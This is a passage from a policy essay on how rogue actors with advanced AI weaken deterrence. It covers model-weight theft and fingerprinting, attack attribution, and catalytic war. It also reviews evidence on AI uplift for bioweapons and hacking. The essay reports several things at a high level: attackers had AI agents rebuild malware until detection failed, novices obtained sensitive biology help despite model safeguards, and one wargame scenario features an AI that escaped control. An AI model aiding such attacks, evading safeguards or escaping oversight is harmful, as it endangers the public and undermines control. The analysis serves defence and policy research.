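Governments may also find it harder to identify attackers. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three people linked to Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that AI could produce cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very hard to trace. The intelligence work that Lieber and Press describe would still help, since an intercepted phone call can reveal a plot whatever the weapon. A pariah state that gave a stolen model to terrorists would therefore run some risk, though probably less than if it gave them a bomb.

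The usual threat against a private company is a lawsuit. According to Lawfare, AI developers may already owe damages under American law if they negligently develop, store or release a system that then causes physical harm. Negligent storage would presumably include leaving model weights easy to steal. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects this body of law to be the main control on frontier AI until regulation arrives, and defends negligence as its standard, with reservations. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* proposes a stricter rule under which the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the full harm.

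Any such rule works only if someone can connect the harm to a particular model. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that a model it was testing had been involved in at least four breaches. Noticing what a stolen copy was doing on somebody else's chips would probably take longer. Damages can't exceed what a company can pay, so they only weakly deter carelessness that might cause a catastrophe. A company that fears ruin also has the same reason to hide a theft as a government that fears bombing, unless the law is more lenient with companies that report promptly.

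### Tracing a stolen model to its source

Investigators who obtain a suspect model's weights can often work out which model it came from. Some developers plant a hidden mark, called a watermark, before release. Fingerprinting instead uses features that the model already has. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) introduces a very simple version that compares how widely the numbers vary within different blocks of weights, a pattern that survives further training. *SELF* (2025) uses mathematical properties that stay the same even if a thief reorders the weights.

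False matches are a serious problem if the result will support a lawsuit or a military threat. Many methods give two models the same text and compare their internal activity on a scale from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) shows that a common version of this test can score two sets of unrelated random numbers at 0.976. A statistical correction cut that to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven separately developed models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, probably because training on similar data makes models represent text in similar ways. One existing method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated.

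Tang and colleagues therefore track how a model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer. They measure how much each layer alters it, how that change differs from those made by neighbouring layers, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. In their tests, these measurements distinguished related models from unrelated ones, even after further training, merging with other models or attempts to disguise them.

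These methods need access to the model's weights. If the thief keeps the weights on a private server, investigators may see only the model's answers. The method in *EverTracer* (2025) doesn't need the weights, but it needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each word or part of a word, which the thief's server may not reveal. The owner must also have trained the model on chosen text before the theft, so that investigators can later check whether the suspect model remembers it. Thieves can also evade identification. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

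Even a perfect match identifies only the developer whose weights were stolen, not who stole them or passed them on. Investigators also have to find the stolen copy before they can match it. Nuclear debris contains material from the bomb, but a virus or malware made with a model's help doesn't contain the model's weights.

### How far the premise holds for each actor

Of all rogue actors, pariah states are the most likely to be deterred by threats, because they have governments and armies to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to respond to an attack in proportion to its size, so a state like North Korea may get away with hacking and theft, and perhaps with supporting small attacks, but still has strong reasons to avoid a catastrophic one. Secretly passing on an AI model is harder to deter because the state is more likely to escape blame.

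Threats can also work on most territorial insurgencies, if someone can affect their local cause and offer them terms. Holding territory makes them easier to punish but also more capable. Litwak notes that Islamic State's conquests gave it access to the chemistry department at Mosul University. He wanted that territory retaken, which would reduce the group's capabilities but also leave it with less to lose.

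The evidence on ransomware gangs is more indirect. Trager and Zagorcheva observe that the police deter many potential criminals without catching every offender. Gang members want to stay alive and free to spend their money, so a credible threat should discourage them from deliberate mass killing. It does much less to stop ordinary extortion, especially if the government sheltering the gang won't act. It also doesn't rule out an accident, or the sale of a dangerous tool to someone with other aims.

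The premise holds best for a cult like Aum Shinrikyo and for some parts of al Qaeda. It may also hold for people who act alone, because they have no organisation whose financiers or local ambitions a state could threaten. CSIS says the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from radicalised individuals and small cells, and expects AI to make such people modestly more competent. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival. In case that changed, they considered civil defence, safeguards on models and stronger nonproliferation, but said they had not found a satisfactory response.

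## How do rogue actors with advanced AI weaken deterrence between states?

A group that nobody can deter is dangerous in itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such groups would also undermine the deterrence that restrains the great powers. A rogue actor could be one more suspect after an anonymous attack, start a fight between two powers by posing as one of them, or attack on a state's behalf so that the state can deny involvement. It could also hold a copy of a model that a state thought it had destroyed, or continue AI research that the great powers had agreed to stop. The case for some of these is much stronger than for others.

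### When is a covert attack worth the risk?

A threat of punishment only works if a state expects worse treatment for attacking than for holding back. When the attack is covert, the state has to allow for the chance that its victim never finds out who did it, and for the chance that the victim punishes it for nothing. The threat deters the state when

(q − r) × C > G

where q is the chance that the victim punishes the state if it is guilty, r is the chance that the victim punishes it if it is innocent, C is the cost of the punishment, and G is what the state would gain from attacking. Suppose C is 100 and G is 30. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, attacking adds 40 to the punishment the state can expect, so it holds back. If q falls to 0.35, attacking adds only 25, and the state attacks. A rise in r has the same effect, because a state that expects blame anyway has less to lose.

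*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives the condition from a game-theoretic model, with C set to 1. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, such as the location of the servers involved or the style of the malicious code. It estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty and retaliates if it is sure enough. The defender gains by punishing the right attacker and loses by punishing the wrong one.

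The defender can fail to notice an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none. Governments and political parties have made all three mistakes. Iranian engineers blamed the damage from the Stuxnet worm on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq, and sent a strike team. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but it was a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired.

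In the model, r includes only false alarms. A state may also be blamed for somebody else's attack, but it runs that risk whatever it does, so the risk doesn't affect its decision.

### More suspects

The number of actors capable of an attack affects how confidently its victim can blame any one of them. Suppose a country suffers an anonymous cyberattack, and that a rival state and ten rogue groups were each equally likely to have carried it out. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance that the rival is guilty is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Investigators then find evidence that is 20 times more likely to turn up if the rival did it than if any one of the groups did. The odds shift from 10 to 1 against the rival's guilt to 2 to 1 in favour, a 67 per cent chance. If the evidence were only twice as likely, the chance would rise to 17 per cent.

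| Groups that could have done it | Chance the rival is guilty, before evidence | After evidence twice as likely if it is | After evidence 20 times as likely if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 67% |

With ten groups on the list, investigators need evidence ten times as strong to be as sure as they would be with one.

Suppose the victim retaliates only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the rival attacked. When the rival does attack, investigators find the strong evidence 30 per cent of the time and the weak evidence 60 per cent of the time. With one other suspect, either is enough, so the victim retaliates 90 per cent of the time and q is 0.9. With ten, only the strong evidence is enough, and q is 0.3. If C is 100 and there are no false alarms, the punishment the rival can expect falls from 90 to 30. An attack worth 50 to the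 rival is therefore deterred when there is one other suspect but not when there are ten, even though the victim is just as strong and just as willing to punish a culprit it can identify.

Baliga and his co-authors argue in The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that real governments have such a threshold and that adversaries exploit it. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* gives some support to the first claim. It describes games in which people playing American officials faced a deadly cyberattack, and the less certain they were that a government was behind it, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against".

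For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise four times, with players acting as the president's senior security advisers after a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped control. A government that doesn't know which of them attacked it therefore can't simply start with a response that suits every suspect. Real officials might be bolder or more cautious than players in a game, but they would face the same difficulty.

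AI might also change the quality of the evidence about who carried out an attack. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it could help investigators sift large amounts of complex information. It could also hinder them if many attackers use similar tools or if AI can imitate another attacker's style. In the example, similar tools would make strong evidence weak.

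The example relies heavily on the assumption that everyone on the list is equally likely to attack. A rival with a long record of hacking would start well above 9 per cent. If it were as likely to attack as all ten groups combined, the top row of the table would apply. The list should also include only groups that could have carried out this attack. If only two of the ten could shut down a power grid, strong evidence would make the rival 91 per cent likely to be guilty. In this example, AI weakens deterrence between states by giving more groups abilities that used to implicate a state.

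### How one attacker emboldens the others

So far, everyone's behaviour in the example has been fixed. Baliga and colleagues show that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, even if they have no contact with it and no interest in its success.

Suppose a criminal group gets an AI hacking tool and starts attacking more often. After any attack, the defender suspects the group more and everyone else less. It is therefore less likely to retaliate against a rival state when that state is guilty, so the rival launches some attacks that it would previously have thought too risky. These extra attacks take suspicion off the remaining attackers, and they attack more as well.

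The process doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its attacks, each would be as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. An attacker that increased its attacks by a larger proportion than the others would draw more suspicion. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, but when one attacker becomes more aggressive, some attackers attack more in equilibrium and none attack less.

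Russia has sometimes hidden its cyberattacks behind a more obvious suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. North Korea and Iran made good cover because both were known for hacking. Russia wanted cover in these cases, but it might have attacked without it.

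The same reasoning counts against concentrating on the most dangerous adversaries. In 2018 the Pentagon said it would focus on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues object that this would encourage smaller attackers, whose attacks would then draw suspicion away from China and Russia. If they are right, keeping hacking tools from a criminal group helps to deter China and Russia, even if the group itself would have done little damage. This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that rogue actors weaken deterrence between states, but it applies only where the rogue actors' attacks look like the states' attacks. A gang that encrypts hospital records for ransom would not be a plausible suspect if a state disabled radar stations.

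A group that ignores the threat of punishment gives other attackers the most cover, because it attacks whenever it can and so draws suspicion away from them. The defender might still want to retaliate against the group, but threatening it won't reduce that cover.

### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that investing in attribution, a natural response, often helps but can make matters worse. They give two examples with invented numbers.

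In one example, the United States is watching for attacks by North Korea. Three quarters of North Korean attacks leave traces that lead to North Korean servers, but similar traces turn up a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. North Korea attacks at 25 per cent of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find after a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. But when they find only the server traces, the missing snippet makes them suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates half as often as before. North Korea now attacks at 33 per cent of its opportunities, because certain punishment after a quarter of its attacks doesn't make up for the lower chance of punishment after the rest.

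In the other example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure enough who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. That makes Saudi Arabia a more plausible culprit even for attacks that look Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those too. Both countries now attack at every opportunity, up from 80 per cent of opportunities for Israel and 50 per cent for Saudi Arabia.

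The Iranian example may be the more relevant one for AI. If AI tools improve defenders' ability to notice intrusions faster than their ability to identify intruders, governments could face a growing number of attacks they can't attribute. Noticing an intrusion is still very valuable because the victim can repair its systems and shut the intruder out, which strengthens deterrence by denial even if deterrence by punishment weakens.

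Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more of the attacks that are easy to attribute. A government can also do better by committing in advance to a rule for retaliating. In a third example, a defender with no such rule retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence, and the attacker never holds back. The best rule is to ignore moderate evidence and retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence, which cuts attacks to a quarter of the attacker's opportunities. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) uses a different model and finds that a defender who can't attribute attacks reliably can still sometimes deter them by signalling how well it could retaliate.

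### Provoking a war between others

During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war. Many thought it unworkable, and it never happened. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, thinks it is becoming more plausible because a third party might now provoke such a war without having a nuclear weapon.

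In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson describes several ways a third party could provoke a nuclear war between two states. A group could hack two rival states at once and make each attack look like the other's work. Or a third state could hire hackers to plant a fake video of one country's generals planning a first strike, so that the other country's AI-assisted intelligence systems pick it up. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders expect the worst of each other, their forces are on alert, and they have only minutes to decide.

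A rogue actor can only start a war this way if the victim blames the wrong state, is confident enough to hit it, and does so before anyone discovers the deception. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The three teenagers of 1998 came closer to provoking a conflict, though they weren't trying to. They led the United States to send a strike team after the wrong culprit during a confrontation with Iraq, but investigators found the mistake before it started a war.

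This danger and the problem of too many suspects partly offset each other, because a state that holds back when it isn't sure who attacked it is hard to provoke. Suppose one of the ten groups in the earlier example has learned to forge the strong evidence perfectly. If the victim doesn't know this, it still thinks the rival is 67 per cent likely to be guilty, and may well retaliate. If the victim does know, the chance falls to 41 per cent, because the evidence now fits the forger as well as the rival. The victim is then less likely to start a war by mistake, but the rival can attack more safely and blame the forger. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, attackers most often imitate suspects who are aggressive and easy to identify, which makes even good evidence against such a suspect harder to trust. They also suggest that misattribution could limit escalation, since the conflict may stop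 if a state hits back at the wrong country and that country can't tell who hit it.

Rogue actors who can imitate states are most dangerous before governments realise how good the imitations are. As governments become more suspicious, mistaken wars become less likely, but attacks become more likely to go unpunished.

Under MAIM, AI training runs would become a new target for this sort of deception. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives cover to a state that wants to disrupt one quietly. A rogue actor could use the same cover to spoil an American training run and plant evidence pointing to China. A developer might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. In either case, each government would readily blame the other because it would already expect sabotage. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes a hotline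 that Washington and Beijing could use to clear up such confusion.

### Hiding behind proxies

A state can also use a real group to attack its rival and then deny responsibility. If this works, q falls without the state having to forge evidence.

There is a strong case that a state could not give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. In their policy brief for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press point out that a government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years. They find it implausible that Pakistan would stake its future on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, or that Iran would rely on Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. But a long partnership would lead investigators from the group to its sponsor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) is less optimistic, and warns against relying too much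 on the ability to trace nuclear material.

Giving a group an AI model takes much less trust than giving it a warhead. A government that hands over a warhead loses a valuable weapon and has to worry about what the group will do with it. With a model, the government keeps its own copy, and it could leave the file where a group is likely to find it without making contact, so there would be no partnership to trace. However, the government would have no say over the target or the timing, and the group could pass the model to the government's own enemies. A cautious state would probably use proxies for small attacks that would do it little harm if they went wrong, as many states already do with conventional weapons.

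A state can sometimes hide its role in an attack by inventing a proxy. During the 2016 American election, Russian security agencies that had hacked the Democratic National Committee pretended to be a lone Romanian hacker, "Guccifer 2.0". Investigators initially believed the story. Such a claim is easier to believe when AI lets lone hackers do what used to take an intelligence agency. Investigators often reason that only a state could have carried out an attack. AI would make that inference less reliable, even when no rogue actor was involved.

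One answer is to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, which would give them a reason to control their own hackers. Baliga and colleagues think this would too often punish innocent governments, since attackers can route an attack through servers almost anywhere. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that companies, researchers and individual developers often stand between state regulation and non-state use, which makes it hard to say where a government's responsibility ends.

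### Sabotage after a model has spread

The mechanisms so far concern punishment after an attack. MAIM instead depends on states being able to disable a dangerous AI project, and rogue actors could weaken it in a different way.

A state can prevent a model from being created by wrecking its training run. But if thieves have already copied the finished weights, bombing the developer's data centre destroys many chips and leaves the copies intact. The state would have to find every copy, perhaps on rented machines in countries it has no dispute with. A threat to destroy the original also becomes much less useful in bargaining, because the owner can no longer remove the danger by giving in.

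The proposed escalation ladder could add to this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with covert measures that states might take against each other, including stealing model weights. A state may learn what its rival has built by stealing the weights, but it also puts another copy on another set of computers, where a third party might steal it.

Even so, stolen copies make less difference to the danger that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent, a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Running that many would require a large data centre, which a saboteur could still find and disable. A gang with a stolen model and a few chips could not attempt it. After a leak, sabotage could therefore still delay a bid for superintelligence, but it would do little to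 stop people who already had the model from using it as a hacking or biology tool.

A pariah state with a large stock of smuggled chips might attempt an ambitious AI project, but it would need a site that others could attack. A great power would usually be less afraid to attack that site than one in another great power, unless the pariah state had nuclear weapons. Model theft by a large rival is a separate problem. A rival with its own data centres could build on the stolen model, which would leave other states less time to sabotage what it built next.

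### Restraint when others carry on

Two states may refrain from a dangerous project because each expects the other to refrain as well. They gain less from this restraint if someone else goes ahead with the project.

Suppose, again for illustration, that each of two powers has a 20 per cent chance of causing a global disaster if it races, and none if it holds back. If nobody else is involved and the risks are independent, mutual restraint cuts the total risk from 36 per cent to zero. Now suppose that others have a 10 per cent chance of causing a similar disaster whatever the two powers do. Restraint then cuts the risk from about 42 per cent to 10, a reduction of about 32 percentage points. If the others' chance is 50 per cent, restraint cuts the risk from 68 per cent to 50, a reduction of 18 points, which is half the original 36.

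How much rogue actors weaken deterrence depends on how close they are to being able to do something as dangerous as the great powers could. Chan writes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top models, and that the two countries have most of the largest computing clusters. A criminal group with a good hacking model would be dangerous, but it would give Washington no reason to abandon an agreement with Beijing about superintelligence, because racing China wouldn't make the group less dangerous.

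The argument gets stronger the longer restraint lasts, because everyone behind the frontier has more time to catch up. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open models were not far behind those of industry. Two powers that held back for a year or two would lose little of their lead. After ten years, several other states might already have passed the limit the two had agreed to, which would give leaders who disliked the agreement a good excuse to leave it.

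### Which threats still work?

Rogue actors with AI do little to weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation for an open nuclear attack. Satellites detect missile launches, and Generous and colleagues think that these and nuclear forensics mean an attacker can't hope to escape blame. Groups with a good AI model aren't suspects if they couldn't have launched the missiles. Rogue actors also do little to weaken deterrence against invasion, because an army that wants to hold territory can't stay anonymous for long. They could still cause trouble by hacking the systems that warn of an attack or carry orders to the missiles. Johnson thinks this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups at present, but expects AI to make it easier.

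Cyber conflict is a better test of the argument, because it has involved many states, gangs and individuals for decades, and victims have often been unsure whom to blame. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American systems. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Chinese civilians or another country posing as China could have been responsible. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate. States have also used cyberattacks to avoid escalation. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* describes operations against North Korea's weapons programme that demonstrated American capability without starting a larger conflict.

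Covert attacks are common and often go unpunished, which fits the view that doubt about the culprit weakens deterrence. But none of this has led to a war between great powers, so the record gives much less support to the idea that confusion about the culprit leads to war.

The record of cyberattacks may be reassuring only because the attacks have been limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations because attackers have had trouble predicting the effects of their operations, working within complicated secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A government can ignore stolen files, but it may not be able to ignore a month without electricity. It would also investigate a blackout like that much harder, as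 governments do after terrorist attacks that kill many people, so the worst attacks might be easier to attribute than the record of minor ones suggests.

Rogue actors with advanced AI therefore most weaken threats of retaliation for serious covert attacks that either a state or a rogue actor could plausibly carry out. Large cyberattacks are the clearest case, and quiet sabotage of AI projects could become another. Attacks with slow-acting biological weapons would also qualify if AI made such weapons available to small groups. Deterrence by denial could still work against all of these attacks, but the defences would have to withstand more attackers with better tools.

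## What can rogue actors do with AI today?

A small group is a plausible suspect for a serious covert attack only if it could have carried one out. By late 2026, AI was helping criminals hack on a scale that used to take a large, skilled team. There was much less evidence that it could help untrained people make a biological weapon. Terrorists had mostly used it for propaganda and for planning familiar kinds of attack.

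### What biology tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test is a common way to check whether AI models could help with dangerous biology. It has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, though according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) it excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones, which helps to explain why experts scored only 21.1 per cent on the questions that don't require images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

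Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with little experience of biology could use this knowledge. They gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours, with either a choice of AI models or only the internet. With the models, novices were about four times as accurate and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

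However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying the model's answers, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong and work out why an experiment failed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

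### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of AI help in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

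Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict the results. Far fewer participants finished than they or Active Site expected, and AI made no clear difference:

| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks: Active Site's assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
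| Completed the core tasks: forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Participants with AI also got further through almost every procedure, although both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. These results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with mid-2025 models giving novices the skills of a virologist.

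Some of the failures were due to incorrect advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

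Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger benefit. But such trials are so slow that developers have usually released better models by the time results appear. Active Site's trial took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Even a trial in which novices did well would leave out much of what an attacker needs. Active Site provided a working laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, put the steps together, and turn the result into a weapon. But the trial included only novices, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers, who would have been better at judging a model's advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing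 the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks using other software, could also help experts generate and test far more designs with specialised biological tools. A group that includes a few trained biologists may therefore be more dangerous than the novices researchers have mostly studied.

### Hacking with AI

Hackers have already used AI in real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage used Anthropic's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it.

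Russia had capable hackers before AI, so the criminal cases are better evidence about rogue actors. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic's report also covers Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop producing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), according to CyberScoop.

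Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, and that investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to identify the attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks as cheaper rather than new, but lower costs still add suspects because more actors can afford to carry out such attacks.

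Anthropic chose these examples because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examine a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

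Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About two thirds developed malware, but only 6.5 per cent used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network. The most dangerous case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and suspected was state-sponsored. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, using software they had built to let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated used this approach.

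A randomised trial found much less benefit from AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and asked everyone to attempt three complete attacks. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but most differences in the study were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

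Part of the explanation may be that criminals can choose their victims. Someone who scans thousands of companies needs only a few with poor security, whereas the participants had to attack the systems they were given. The trial also ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, and the models refused some requests from half of the participants with AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

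The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

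The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack a well-defended one. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the version released in April later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed. That result matters because attackers would need to control industrial equipment to cause some of the most serious physical damage.

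Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing a program to exploit it. It combined the results of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued, a model this strong would have appeared around November 2026, so Mythos Preview let defenders see these abilities early.

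The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. In May 2026, 21 major organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

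In June, the US government banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its related Fable models up to August 2026, so the attacks on record came from people using weaker models.

### How terrorists use AI

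Terrorists have gained less from AI than criminals have. According to CSIS, terrorist groups are cautious and usually adopt tools that are already on sale, widely used or proven by others. At its height, for example, Islamic State used social media more effectively than most governments did. Its Khorasan branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, and has made fake news bulletins. CSIS expects AI to change terrorism through many small improvements rather than a sudden transformation.

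Some attackers have also used AI for planning. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about explosives. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense article by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst, reports that American police described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case in which ChatGPT helped someone build an explosive device. It also reports that researchers found that the Nigerian group Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and fix weapons.

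Brobst argues that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction and too little on everyday help with guns, bombs and logistics. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. This comparison may exaggerate how much a chatbot could help, because the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and had to obtain and assemble thousands of pounds of material. But Brobst's main point still holds. Conventional attacks kill thousands of people every year, so slightly improving many of them could cause more deaths than helping with an exotic weapon that the attackers never manage to build.

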